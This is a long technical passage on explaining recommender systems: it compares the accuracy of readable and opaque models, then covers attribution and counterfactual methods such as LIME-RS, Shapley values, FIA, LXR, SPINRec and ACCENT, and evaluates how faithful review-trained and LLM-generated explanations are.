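The same reproduction compared several designs on predicting star ratings. The figures are root-mean-square errors in stars, so lower is better.

| Model | Amazon films and TV | TripAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| Item neighbours | 1.045 | 0.890 |
| User neighbours | 0.960 | 0.836 |
| Text profile | 0.952 | 0.809 |
| Matrix factorization (opaque) | 0.925 | 0.786 |

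Item neighbours, which produce the familiar "because you watched" explanations, have an error about 13% larger than matrix factorization's on both datasets. The text profile's error is about 3% larger. *SteerEval* reports that most earlier studies found that text profiles perform about as well as existing systems, and *SciNUP* notes that they work especially well for new users, who have too little history for the other methods.

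However, a low rating error can make a model look better than it is. Matrix factorization has the lowest error in the table, but when it had to pick the chosen item out of 100, it reached only the 55th percentile, about the same as the text profile. The version trained to rank reached the 81st. The training objective mattered far more here than whether the model was readable.

Pan and colleagues report that their rules did not reduce ranking quality. On nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right items near the top, their model scored 0.358, 0.326 and 0.098 on three datasets, while the best of three opaque models scored 0.353, 0.323 and 0.095. The gains are between 1% and 3%, and the opaque models are older designs, the strongest of which, MultVAE, dates from 2018. The result is good evidence that a readable model can match the opaque models of a few years ago on small data,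 but it does not show that one could match a current platform's ranker.

Large platforms answer that models nobody can read are more accurate, and that the added accuracy benefits users more than a reason would. Several findings support the claim about accuracy. Neighbour models perform worse than matrix factorization in the table, and Zhang's model performed best with hidden factors. Recommender data also differ from the data in Rudin's examples. Age and number of past offences are meaningful on their own, whereas a viewing table has a column for every film, and a single column contains very little information. Most of the information lies in combinations of thousands of columns, which embeddings summarise.

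The platforms' move towards rankers that are neural from end to end points the same way. Commercial secrecy explains this less well than it explains COMPAS. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, relays the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument that black boxes persist because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their heads. That fits companies that sell scores. A streaming service sells films, not its recommender, so it would lose little by switching to a readable model that worked as well. Streaming services have not switched, which is some evidence that no readable model works as well, though it may also mean that they have not tried hard to build one.

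The size of the gain is much harder to establish. Pan's largest dataset has 12,171 users and 9,252 items, while some platforms choose from billions of items. Outsiders cannot run the comparison at that scale because they lack the platforms' data. Rudin's weaker proposal would settle the question by requiring a platform to train its best readable model on the same logs and publish the difference. If the difference were 1% of viewing time, many users might accept it in exchange for reasons they could rely on.

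Some engineers now combine the two. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed system in which users can read and edit a list of their interests. Their edits persist and affect retrieval, ranking and delivery, but the existing rankers stay in place. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) likewise attaches an editable text profile to an existing collaborative-filtering model. The paper calls the result interpretable by design, which is true of the profile but not of the model it is attached to. Users of such a system get a control they can understand, but to explain why a particular item came first, the service still has to work out the reason afterwards from a ranker that nobody can read.

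## Finding which past actions produced a recommendation

Attribution is one way to work out a reason for a recommendation after the fact. It scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. For the film service, each film the viewer has watched gets a score.

### Contributions to the score and to the lead

The film model adds up the embeddings of the watched films, so its attributions are exact. The dot product of a watched film's embedding with T's is that film's contribution to T's score, and the dot product with R's is its contribution to R's score. The first minus the second is its contribution to T's lead over R.

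| Film | To T's score | To R's score | To T's lead | Scores without the film | First without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1.85 | −0.75 | T 2.3, R 0.75 | T |
| B | 2.2 | 0.9 | +1.3 | T 1.2, R 1.7 | R |
| C | 0.1 | −0.85 | +0.95 | T 3.3, R 3.45 | R |
| D | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | T 3.4, R 1.9 | T |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.6 | +0.8 | | |

"Because you watched A" correctly explains part of T's score, since A supplies 1.1 of the 3.4 points, but it doesn't explain why T ranks above R. A adds even more to R's score, so a viewer who deleted A to get rid of T would increase T's lead from 0.8 to 1.55.

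C adds almost nothing to T's score, so a list of reasons for that score would leave it out. But C lowers R's score by 0.85 points, and without C the viewer would see R instead of T. Only B is a good reason for both T's score and its rank. An explanation of why an item came first should therefore attribute its lead over a specific rival to past actions, and the answer can change with the rival.

The drops in the table add up to T's score only because the model is additive. Suppose the model also gave T one extra point for anyone who had watched both A and B, so that T scored 4.4. Removing A would now lower T's score by 2.1 points, removing B by 3.2 and removing C by 0.1. These drops add up to 5.4, one more than T's score, because the extra point is lost whether A or B is removed and so is counted twice. Neural recommenders have many such joint effects, and attribution methods differ partly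 in how they divide them among the past actions.

### A simple model fitted nearby: LIME-RS

LIME-RS, which fits a linear model to the recommender's scores for altered inputs, is a version for recommenders of LIME, a general method for explaining single predictions of any model. It needs only the recommender's outputs, and the weights of the linear model serve as the explanation. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, give the quantity that the fit minimises:

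Σ π(x′) × (f(x′) − e(x′))² + Ω(e)

Here f is the recommender, e is the linear model, x′ is an altered input, and Ω is a penalty for complicated explanations. The weight π(x′) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x′ and the real input grows, so inputs close to the real one count most in the fit. The parameter σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks.

On the original film model, LIME-RS would recover 1.1, 2.2, 0.1 and 0 from almost any sample of altered histories. With the extra point for watching both A and B, the fitted weights depend on how much each history counts. If all 16 possible histories count equally, A gets a weight of 1.6. If only histories with at most one film missing count, A gets 2.1. The recommender doesn't determine which σ is right, so whoever runs the method has to choose. *On the Bias-Variance Characteristics of LIME and SHAP* (2022) lists this among LIME's known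 weaknesses, along with unstable output and the lack of a theoretical guarantee that could stand up in court. It also found that LIME did worse on users with sparse data and comparatively well on users with dense data.

Researchers use the name LIME-RS for two different procedures. Barkan and colleagues alter the user's history to get a weight for each film watched. Anelli and colleagues describe a version that varies the recommended item and gives weights to its features, such as genres. If the recommended film is *The Matrix*, an invented variant could be nonsense, such as *The Matrix* as a western, so this version samples real films, favoring popular ones. Popular films may not resemble *The Matrix*, so the fitted model may pick up general trends in the data and miss what mattered for this film.

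Anelli and colleagues tested LIME-RS by explaining each user's top film ten times, changing only the random seed. They concluded that the explanations varied from run to run and did not reliably match the film's genres, and they advise against applying LIME-RS directly to recommenders. Both systems they tested were simple content-based models, so the problem does not come from model complexity.

### Averaging over every order: Shapley values

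SHAP4Rec divides the score with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Imagine adding the watched films to an empty history one at a time and noting how much each one raises T's score when it arrives. The amount depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. For film i in a history of n films:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

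The sum runs over every subset S of the other films, |S| is the number of films in S, and f is the recommender's score. In the film model with the extra point, A is added after B in half of all orders, and is credited with the point in those orders. A therefore gets 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, B gets 2.7, C 0.1 and D 0. These add up to 4.4, because Shapley values always sum to the score of the full history minus the score of an empty one.

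The amount of computation grows with the number of subsets. Four films have 16 subsets, but the average user in MovieLens 1M, a standard set of film ratings, has about 95 films after the usual filtering, which makes roughly 4 × 10²⁸ subsets. SHAP4Rec therefore groups the history into ten clusters of films with similar audiences and computes a value for each cluster, which takes 1,024 subsets. The result can show that a group of films mattered, but not which film in the group did.

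*Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to find noisy entries in training data. It estimates the values with FastSHAP, a trained network that needs only a single pass. Shapley values are also quick to compute for models built from decision trees, which is partly why *FIRE* uses the tree model XGBoost.

Shapley values also measure something different from what the film service asked about. A's value is 1.6, but deleting A from the full history would lower T's score by 2.1. The value is an average that includes A's effect in many smaller histories this viewer never had, so it divides the credit fairly but predicts the effect of one deletion poorly.

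### What training on an action changed: FIA

LIME-RS and SHAP4Rec change the history that goes into a trained model. This works for recommenders that build the user's embedding from the history on each visit, as the film model does. Classic matrix factorization stores an embedding for each user, so deleting a film from the history changes nothing until the next training run. Explaining its recommendations requires estimating how the prediction would change if the film had never been in the training data.

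Retraining without each film in turn would answer that question, but at great expense. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the answer from the model as it stands. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, brought them to recommenders under the name FIA, for fast influence analysis. The estimate for removing a training rating z is:

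change in prediction ≈ (1/n) × ∇g · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

It reads most easily from right to left:

1. ∇L(z) is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to fit the rating worse. Training on the rating pulls them the opposite way, so removing it lets them drift in this direction.
2. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total training error rises as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse turns the lost pull into an estimated shift of the parameters. Parameters that many other ratings hold in place shift little.
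3. ∇g measures how the prediction responds to that shift, and n is the number of training ratings.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so even an efficient version of the calculation took minutes per prediction on MovieLens. Cheng and colleagues cut this to about a second for matrix factorization. Their method, FIA, uses the fact that a prediction for one user and one film depends only on their two embeddings, and only ratings by that user or of that film affect those embeddings directly. FIA ignores all other parameters and ratings, which reduces a million ratings to a few hundred.

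The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. Neural networks have no such surface, so researchers add a small constant to the Hessian to make the calculation work. FIA also treats shared parameters as fixed. In neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which passes the two embeddings through a neural network, these parameters include the network's weights, which every rating helps train.

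To check the estimates, Cheng and colleagues took 100 predictions, removed the most influential rating for each and retrained. The estimated and actual changes correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 for matrix factorization and 0.92 to 0.93 for NCF. They left out less influential ratings because the randomness of retraining hides small effects, so the test supports the estimates only for the most influential rating for each prediction.

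The worked example for FIA shows a different problem. The model predicted that one user would give *The Lion King* 4.04 stars, and the proposed explanation attributed this mostly to six earlier ratings. The largest influence among the six is 0.036 stars. Four of the six are ratings of 3, and the model would have predicted a *higher* score without them. FIA sorted the ratings by the size of their influence and ignored the sign, so its list of reasons for recommending the film included ratings that counted against it. Keeping only the ratings whose removal lowers the prediction would correct this, but they would still account for a very small part of the 4.04.

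### A network trained to explain: LXR

The methods described so far start from scratch for each recommendation. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2024) introduced LXR (Learning to eXplain Recommendations), which trains a second network, the explainer, to explain a recommendation in one step. The explainer takes a user's history and a recommended item and outputs a mask, which gives each film in the history a number between 0 and 1, higher for films that mattered more.

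Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, extend LXR to pairs of items and write out the training objective. For a history x, a mask m and the recommender's score f for film T, three of its terms are:

- −log f(x × m), which is small when the highly rated films alone are enough to give T a high score.
- log f(x × (1 − m)), which is small when T scores badly without them.
- |m|, the sum of the mask, which keeps the number of highly rated films down.

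Training adjusts the explainer and leaves the recommender unchanged. It calculates the adjustments by working backwards through the recommender, so LXR works only if the recommender is differentiable, meaning its output changes smoothly with its input. Most neural models are differentiable, but decision trees and hard filters are not.

LXR also assumes that the recommender responds to fractional inputs much as it does to real ones. Training multiplies the history by fractions, so the recommender receives films marked as 0.4 watched. No real user produces such inputs, and the recommender's response to them may be a poor guide to its response to real histories. LXR further assumes that the recommender stays the same. The explainer is trained on one particular recommender, so it goes out of date when the service retrains that recommender.

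To explain why T beat R, Varasteh and colleagues compute one mask for T and one for R and combine them as m = m(T) × (1 − m(R)), which favours films that helped T and did not help R. They also add a training term that rewards a wide gap between the two scores. The product can miss films that mattered because they lowered R's score. In the example, removing C puts R first, but C contributes only 0.1 to T, so a mask that reflects contributions to T gives C a number near 0. Multiplying by 1 − m(R) cannot raise that number, because a mask that runs from 0 to 1 cannot record that C lowered R's score. Training on the gap between scores could partly make up for this by raising C's number in T's mask.

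### Path integration and the trouble with an empty history: SPINRec

A gradient measures how fast the score changes as one input changes slightly. It is a cheap attribution but can mislead. If T's score is already near its ceiling, the gradient for every film is close to 0, even for a film that did much to bring the score up there. Path integration avoids this by moving gradually from a baseline, a reference input, to the user's real history, and averaging the gradient along the way. For film i:

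m(i) = (x(i) − z(i)) × average of ∂f/∂x(i) on the straight line from z to x

Here x(i) is 1 if the user watched film i and 0 otherwise, and z(i) is the same for the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, f(x) − f(z).

The obvious baseline, an all-zero history, causes two problems. A film that the user has not watched has x(i) = 0 and z(i) = 0, so the first factor is 0 and the film gets no attribution, even if its absence affects the model's output. About 97% of the entries in MovieLens 1M are zeros, so this excludes nearly the whole input. The path also starts at a user with no history, unlike the users in the training data, and the gradients there can be weak or misleading. A black baseline image causes the same trouble in image models, where dark parts of a photograph receive distorted attributions.

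SPINRec, the method that Barkan and colleagues propose, replaces the empty history with the histories of real users:

1. Sample several users from the data. About ten are enough, since adding more hardly improves the result.
2. For each sampled history, integrate along the line from it to the user's own history.
3. Test each resulting list of attributions by removing or adding the films it ranks highest and rerunning the recommender.
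4. Keep the list that does best on the test.

In the film example, suppose the sampled user watched A and a fifth film, E, whose embedding is (−0.5, −0.5). E contributes −1.5 to T's score, so T scores 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4 for that user, 3.8 less than for our viewer. Path integration attributes 2.2 of this gap to B, 0.1 to C, 0 to D and 1.5 to E. E's share is positive because our viewer did not watch it, and watching it would have lowered T's score. A gets 0 because both users watched it.

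That zero is correct if the question is why T scores higher for this viewer than for that stranger, but wrong if the question is what makes up T's score. A's number therefore depends on which stranger the method happened to sample. An engineer can accept this, but a viewer who reads the resulting list won't know that it depends on a comparison with someone else.

In tests by Barkan and colleagues, plain path integration already performed well. Sampling added little for matrix factorization but more for NCF and for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses a user's history into a short list of numbers and uses them to rebuild scores for all items. That fits their account, because models of this kind make more use of what a user has not watched.

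### Searching for the smallest change

An attribution gives every film in the user's history a score, whereas a counterfactual explanation is a claim that the recommendation would have been different without a few named films. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "You were recommended 'John Wick' because you previously liked 'Taken' and 'The Equalizer'", where *Mean Girls* would have been recommended otherwise. Producing such an explanation requires finding the smallest set of films whose removal would rank the alternative above the recommended film. Checking every possible set is easy for a history of four films, which has 15 sets, but impossible for a history of 95.

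Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, search greedily. Their method, ACCENT, takes influence estimates from FIA and subtracts each film's influence on the rival's score from its influence on the recommended item's score. It then goes through these steps:

1. Take one rival from the top of the list, usually the top 5, 10 or 20.
2. Sort the watched films by how much they contribute to the lead over that rival.
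3. Remove films in that order, subtracting each contribution from the lead, until the lead is negative.
4. Give up on this rival if the next film does not help.
5. Repeat for the other rivals and keep the smallest set found.

In the film example, T leads by 0.8 and B contributes 1.3 to that lead, so ACCENT stops after removing one film. Sorting by contribution to T's own score also starts with B, so it gives the same result. The results differ if the model subtracts a fixed 1 point from R's score, perhaps because R is less popular, which raises T's lead to 1.8. Sorting by contribution to the lead then removes B and C, which together contribute 2.25, and R wins by 0.45. Sorting by contribution to T's score removes B, A, C and then D, but T stays ahead throughout because removing A and D lowers R's score more than T's. Tran and colleagues also found that ranking films by influence on the recommended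 item alone produced sets 1.5 to 1.7 times as large.

For an additive model, this search is exact because removing the largest contributions first gives the smallest possible set. We can also easily tell when no such set exists. The films that favour T over R contribute 2.25 in total, so if T led by more than that, for instance because everyone watches T, no deletion could put R first.

For neural models, these explanations are not certain to be correct. When Tran and colleagues retrained without the films in each set, the predicted film replaced the original recommendation in about 82% of cases for a recommender that uses relations between items, but in only 57% for NCF. One cause is that FIA ignores the shared network. Another is that ACCENT adds up the influences of single films, which can overestimate the effect of removing them together and stop the search too early. *On the Relationship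 Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) also warns that greedy search can produce smaller sets with more errors. Tran and colleagues suggest retraining after the search stops and resuming it if the prediction was wrong. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Learning to Counterfactually Explain Recommendations*, avoid repeated retraining by training a separate model to predict the effect of removing part of a user's history.

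If a recommender takes the user's history as input, any attribution method can set the order in which past actions are removed, and the recommender can be rerun after each removal to measure the effect instead of estimating it. Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026), in *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, did this with LXR on film, music and image data. They removed the items with the highest attribution scores one at a time until the recommended item fell ten places. For the top recommendation, the best explainer needed between 7 and 25 removals on average, depending on the data and the recommender. They doubt that users could easily follow more than five.

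A better search would not shorten the sets much. For MovieLens users with fairly small sets, a partial brute-force search found sets of 7 films on average, against 8 to 10 for LXR. Falling ten places is a stricter condition than losing first place, so the film service would probably need fewer films. Still, a recommendation that depends on many weak contributions has no short counterfactual, whichever method is used.

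The rule for when an explainer stops adding films matters as much as the order in which it adds them. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares explainers that return a set of films to remove. On MovieLens with matrix factorization, LXR named every film with a mask value above 0.5, which came to 11 on average. Removing them pushed the recommended item out of the top three in 81% of cases. ACCENT named one film and succeeded in 18%. It stops as soon as it expects another item to overtake the recommended one, which is probably too soon when the item has to leave the top three.

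### When there are several answers, or none

The film example has two smallest counterfactuals, because removing either B or C alone puts R first. Such ties are common. In the reproduction of LXR by Varasteh and colleagues, LXR and a simple measure of similarity between embeddings often gave sets of comparable size, but the overlap between the sets was only 0.16 to 0.36, where 1 means identical lists.

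The service can use its written purpose to choose between true explanations. Here, the viewer wants fewer films like T. Deleting C from the viewing history would put R in first place but leave T second with 3.3 points, while deleting B would cut T's score to 1.2. "Because you watched C" passes the test of deleting the named film, but it would disappoint the viewer, who would still see T one place lower. The service should therefore name B, and its test should check T's score as well as its rank.

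Popular items often have no counterfactual. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh and colleagues' best explainer found a change to the user's history that reversed the order of two recommended items in 77% to 92% of cases. The search may have missed some of the remaining counterfactuals because it considers only films that the explainer ranks highly, but in other cases there is probably none to find. For example, no realistic change to one person's history would make a mass-market recommender prefer Abbas Kiarostami's *A Taste of Cherry* to *Barbie*. The faithful explanation there would be that most people watch *Barbie*.

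Popular films in the user's *history* cause a different problem. Telling science-fiction fans that *Interstellar* would not have appeared without *Star Wars*, *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* and *2001* does not help if they can't imagine having skipped those films. In the reproduction of LXR, leaving out the most popular 15% of items shrank the average explanation from 6 items to 3 on the music data with matrix factorization, but it also cut the share of recommendations with any explanation from 98% to 33%. A team that wants short, specific reasons may have to leave most recommendations unexplained.

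### Choosing a method for a model

The first step is to check whether the model needs any of these methods. Barkan and colleagues and both studies by Varasteh's group test on a matrix factorization model. It is the film model with longer embeddings and a final step that squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the order of the recommendations. Each past action's contribution to a score can therefore be read off directly, as in the table at the start. This may be why plain embedding similarity matched or beat LXR on that model in most of the comparisons. A trained explainer is useful only for models whose scores are not sums of contributions from past actions.

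| Recommender | Suitable method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour model, or a sum of embeddings | Read the contributions and subtract the rival's | Long histories give many tiny contributions |
| Stored user embeddings (classic matrix factorization, NCF) | FIA for the score, ACCENT for the rank | Estimates ignore shared weights, so retrain on a sample of cases |
| Decision trees on named features | Shapley values | Values divide credit and do not predict the effect of a deletion |
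| Neural network that takes the history as input | SPINRec, or LXR if explanations must appear at once | SPINRec's numbers depend on the sampled users, and LXR needs retraining with the model |
| Any model whose outputs alone are available | Delete films one at a time, or use LIME-RS or clustered Shapley values | One-at-a-time deletion misses joint effects, and LIME-RS can change between runs |

Recommenders built on a graph of all users and items fit none of these rows well, because other people's actions also shape the result. Nguyen and colleagues tried explainers designed for graph-based networks. On the two larger datasets, the most effective ones removed tens of thousands of links to displace a recommendation, and others ran out of memory. A service could limit the search to the user's own actions. This would keep the explanation short and other people's behaviour private, but it would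 miss any influence from the rest of the graph.

Rules outside the model also affect which item is recommended. The factor of 0.75 lowered T's score to 2.55, so R appeared on the screen with 2.6. Without A, T would score 1.73 and R 0.75, so "because you watched A" is now a true explanation of R's rank. An explainer with access only to the model would still explain why T came first. Methods that need only outputs, such as one-at-a-time deletion, can treat the model and its rules as a single system and find A. LXR and SPINRec need gradients, which a filter that drops an item does not provide.

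## Putting an explanation into words

Attribution gives the service a row of numbers for film T. Few viewers could use these numbers, so the service has to turn them into a sentence. It can fill the gaps in a fixed template or have a language model put the numbers into words. Much of the research has instead trained text generators on customer reviews, and these generators don't use the numbers.

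### Templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "We suggest [item] mainly because you watched [film]." It needs no training. A program fills the first gap with T and the second with B, the film that contributes most to T's lead. Only the gaps change, so the team can check the fixed words once and then check only the attribution for each recommendation.

A template's fixed words need that check because they can be wrong even when the gaps are filled correctly. "Because you liked B" goes too far if the history records only that the viewer watched B. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives a subtler example. A collaborative-filtering system recommends *The Bourne Identity* and explains that it is an action film with a spy, like the user's favourites. Those facts are correct, but the system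 relied on what other users liked, not on the film's content. The paper's corrected version refers to users who liked "action movies with a spy protagonist", but a pure collaborative filter does not use genre either. "People who watched these films also watched this one" would be safer.

What goes into a template's gap matters just as much. *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) uses templates as a baseline for music and film recommendations. If a listener often plays the artist of a recommended track, the template gives that as the reason, without checking whether those plays affected the ranking. This is the same mistake as naming film D because it shares T's director.

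Templates are also repetitive, and they cannot make an obscure attribution understandable. With Oshchepkov and Tommasel's template for matrix factorization, listeners are told that the model "identified latent taste factors in your history", which is accurate but useless to them.

### Generators trained on reviews

Since about 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to write the whole sentence. NRT, from *Neural Rating Regression with Abstractive Tips Generation for Recommendation* (2017), takes an identifier for a user and one for an item, predicts a rating and writes a short tip. PETER, from *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (2021), uses a transformer to produce a rating and a sentence from the same two identifiers, plus some features of the item if the service has them.

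PEPLER, from *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation* (2022), builds on GPT-2, a language model pretrained on general text. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Personalized and Explainable Recommendations* (2023) describes two versions. One turns each user or item identifier into a list of numbers used in place of a word in the prompt. The other replaces the identifiers with real words, preferring item features that relate to both the user and the item.

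All three learn to reproduce text that customers wrote about items. Training raises the probability the network gives to each next word of that text.

Ma, Ren and Huang (2024), in *XRec*, connected a recommender's embeddings to a larger language model, Llama 2. Their system works in five steps:

1. A graph network learns embeddings of 64 numbers for users and items from the record of who interacted with what.
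2. A language model writes a short text profile of each user and each item.
3. A small adapter converts the embeddings into the form that Llama 2 uses internally and inserts them at every layer.
4. Llama 2 receives the profiles and the item's name, with an instruction to explain in at most 50 words why the user would interact with the item.
5. Training adjusts only the adapter, so that the output comes closer to a target explanation.

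To create each training target, Ma and colleagues had another language model rewrite one customer's review as a reason for enjoying the item. In their example, a diner praises the food and drinks, complains that the service was slow at first, and plans to return. The rewritten version drops the complaint and adds a "cozy atmosphere" that the diner never mentioned. XRec therefore learns from targets that can contain invented facts.

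The graph network in step 1 is itself a recommender, but not necessarily the one that chose the item. *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"* (Mishra, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) describes this independence as XRec's biggest limitation. If the service's own recommender picks something unusual, which is often when users most want a reason, XRec has no access to what led to the choice.

Mishra and colleagues also tested how much the embeddings contribute. On book reviews, the full system scored 67 out of 100 for similarity to the target text, and it scored 58 without the embeddings. It scored 57 when every user and item got the same random embeddings, though they ran that test on only 300 examples. The embeddings help XRec imitate the rewritten reviews, partly by prompting standard openings such as "The user would enjoy". The scores don't measure whether XRec's reasons match any recommender's computation.

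### Why a review is the wrong target

Suppose the viewer watches T and writes, "Gripping, and the soundtrack is superb." Training on that review rewards a generator for producing the word "soundtrack". But the film model has no data on soundtracks, and it ranked T first because of B and C, before the review existed. Even a generator that reproduced the review perfectly would give a false reason for the ranking. More reviews would not help, since they all record what customers thought after buying or watching.

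Using one network for both the rating and the text, as NRT and PETER do, doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, because their training doesn't require the two to agree. *FIRE*, which presents a system that works from attributions instead, compares the tone of each explanation with the rating that the same system predicted. It reports frequent mismatches in most of the systems tested. One PEPLER output for a Yelp business ends "i 'll probably not", meaning that the writer will probably not be back. This would be natural in a customer's review, but it is odd as an explanation for a recommendation.

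The outputs are also generic. One hotel guest in the FIRE study wrote about taking the boat into town to shop and sightsee, but all six review-trained systems wrote about the pool. Only 8% of PETER's sentences about hotels were distinct, compared with 98% of the customers' own. The FIRE paper attributes this to the embeddings, which are learned from few reviews per user and so capture little about any one person.

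### Checking statements one by one

The usual tests miss these faults because they measure how similar a generated text is to a reference text. BERTScore, a common test, matches words by meaning. In an example from FIRE's developers, the reference is "I loved the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view" and the generated text is "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I." BERTScore scores the pair 0.94 out of 1.

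The stricter test by Kabongo and Guigue, which checks single statements against reviews, covered six systems: NRT, PETER, PEPLER, XRec, Att2Seq (a 2017 generator) and CER (a version of PETER that tries to match the text to the rating). It used five categories of Amazon products, with about 164,000 test cases in total, and had four steps:

1. A language model gave each statement in a review a topic from a list of ten for the category, and labelled it positive, negative or neutral.
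2. A fixed rule joined the statements into a reference paragraph. For a sweater, the paragraph states that the user would appreciate the cute design, may dislike the cheap material and seems indifferent to its running true to size.
3. Each system learned from such paragraphs and then wrote explanations for new pairs of users and items.
4. A language model checked each generated statement against the reference, and each reference statement against the generated text.

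The first check in step 4 gives precision, the share of generated statements that the reference supports. The second gives recall, the share of reference statements that the generated text covers. If a system wrote that the user would like the sweater's cute design and its warmth, the reference would support one of its two statements, so precision would be 50%. The text would cover one of three reference statements, so recall would be 33%.

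Precision, in per cent, was far below the BERTScores of 0.81 to 0.90 in every category:

| System | Toys | Clothes | Beauty | Sports | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.4 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Att2Seq | 23.3 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| CER | 19.1 | 22.4 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| PETER | 18.5 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| PEPLER | 15.7 | 24.3 | 19.6 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| XRec | 23.0 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 32.3 |

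Recall ranged from 0.27% for NRT on sports products to 29.86% for XRec on beauty products. Att2Seq, from 2017, had higher precision than the later PETER and PEPLER in every category, so several years of better text generation did not make the statements more accurate. XRec led in four categories but was among the worst on the similarity measures.

Kabongo and Guigue repeated the check with a smaller model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Precision was low again, between 4.7% and 24.8%, but the ranking of the systems changed. XRec came last in every category except toys, where it narrowly avoided last place, and its statements contradicted the reference more often than they agreed with it in every category except clothes. The evidence that all six systems are inaccurate is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which is best.

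The absolute figures are probably too harsh, because the test treats one review as a complete record. Language models also extracted and scored the statements, and could have made errors in both steps. *Beyond Factual Correctness* used a broader record, the item's known attributes, to check the features that an explanation mentions. It found that 47% to 65% of the features PEPLER mentioned were correct, depending on the dataset. The comparison is rough because the products and the unit of measurement differ, but it suggests a good part of the gap comes from short reviews.

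Neither test measures faithfulness. A system that copied the customer's review word for word would get 100% on Kabongo and Guigue's test without explaining the ranking. The explanation "We suggest T because you watched B" would get 0% even if it were faithful, since reviewers rarely mention what else they watched.

### Giving the attribution to a language model

FIRE starts from the reasons of a model that it can read. It builds that model from reviews but uses them only as data about people and items:

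1. A language model reads each review and extracts what the customer needed and which feature of the item met or failed that need.
2. A clustering program groups similar phrases, into 52 groups each for needs and features in the hotel data and 90 each in the film and restaurant data. A language model names each group.
3. Every user gets two numbers for each group of needs, and every item two for each group of features. One counts the reviews that mention the group and the other adds up their ratings.
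4. The tree model XGBoost uses these numbers to predict whether the user will feel positive, neutral or negative about the item.
5. Shapley values divide the prediction among the named groups.
6. A language model receives the names of up to five groups with the largest values and the predicted feeling, and writes 20 to 30 words.

FIRE's recommendations were about as accurate as those of the best review-trained systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, FIRE scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, while the best review-trained systems scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63.

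The table sets the three approaches side by side.

| System | Input to the text | What the text generator learns to reproduce | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | An attribution | Nothing | A fixed sentence with names filled in |
| NRT | User and item identifiers | Customers' tips | A rating and a short tip |
| PETER | Identifiers, sometimes item features | Customers' reviews | A rating and a sentence |
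| PEPLER | Identifiers or item features, as a prompt | Customers' reviews | A sentence |
| XRec | Embeddings and text profiles | A language model's rewrite of one review | Up to 50 words |
| FIRE | Names of influential groups, predicted feeling | Nothing | 20 to 30 words |

FIRE turns the computation into a sentence much more directly than the review-trained systems do, but it loses information in step 6. It picks the groups by absolute size, so a group that counted against the prediction can be among the five. The prompt then lists only the groups' names, without sizes or signs, so the language model may praise a hotel for being clean even if "cleanliness" lowered the chance of a positive prediction.

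The prompt also requires the explanation to connect a need to a feature. Sometimes the five groups are all needs or all features, and the output then mentions only one kind. FIRE counts these outputs as failures, but they may be faithful, because the recommender's main reasons were all of one kind and a language model that followed the instruction would have had to invent the other.

The developers compared the needs and features named in the final sentence with those in the customer's later review, an odd standard for a project that rejects reviews as explanations. They didn't test the sentence against the model, for instance by removing a named group and seeing whether the prediction changed. FIRE matched the feature in 24% to 50% of cases and beat most rivals, which shows that it is better at anticipating reviews but not that its reasons are faithful to the model.

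### How the prompt changes the reason

The instructions to the language model can matter more than the recommender it is explaining. Oshchepkov and Tommasel tested this with a nearest-neighbour model, a matrix factorization and a plain popularity list that ranks items the same way for everybody. For 50 users in each of two datasets, they explained the top five recommendations with a template and with four prompts:

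- The minimal prompt gave the item and one sentence on how the recommender works.
- The context prompt added the user's profile, favourite artists or genres, and recent history.
- The reasoning prompt gave the same context and asked the model to analyse the user's preferences first.
- The critic prompt gave the same context and asked for the voice of a critic writing a personal newsletter.

A language model then graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. For the popularity list on the music data, the template could only state that a track was popular, and it averaged 1.93. The three prompts with user context averaged between 4.05 and 4.18. On transparency, the template scored 1.01 and the reasoning prompt scored 3.71.

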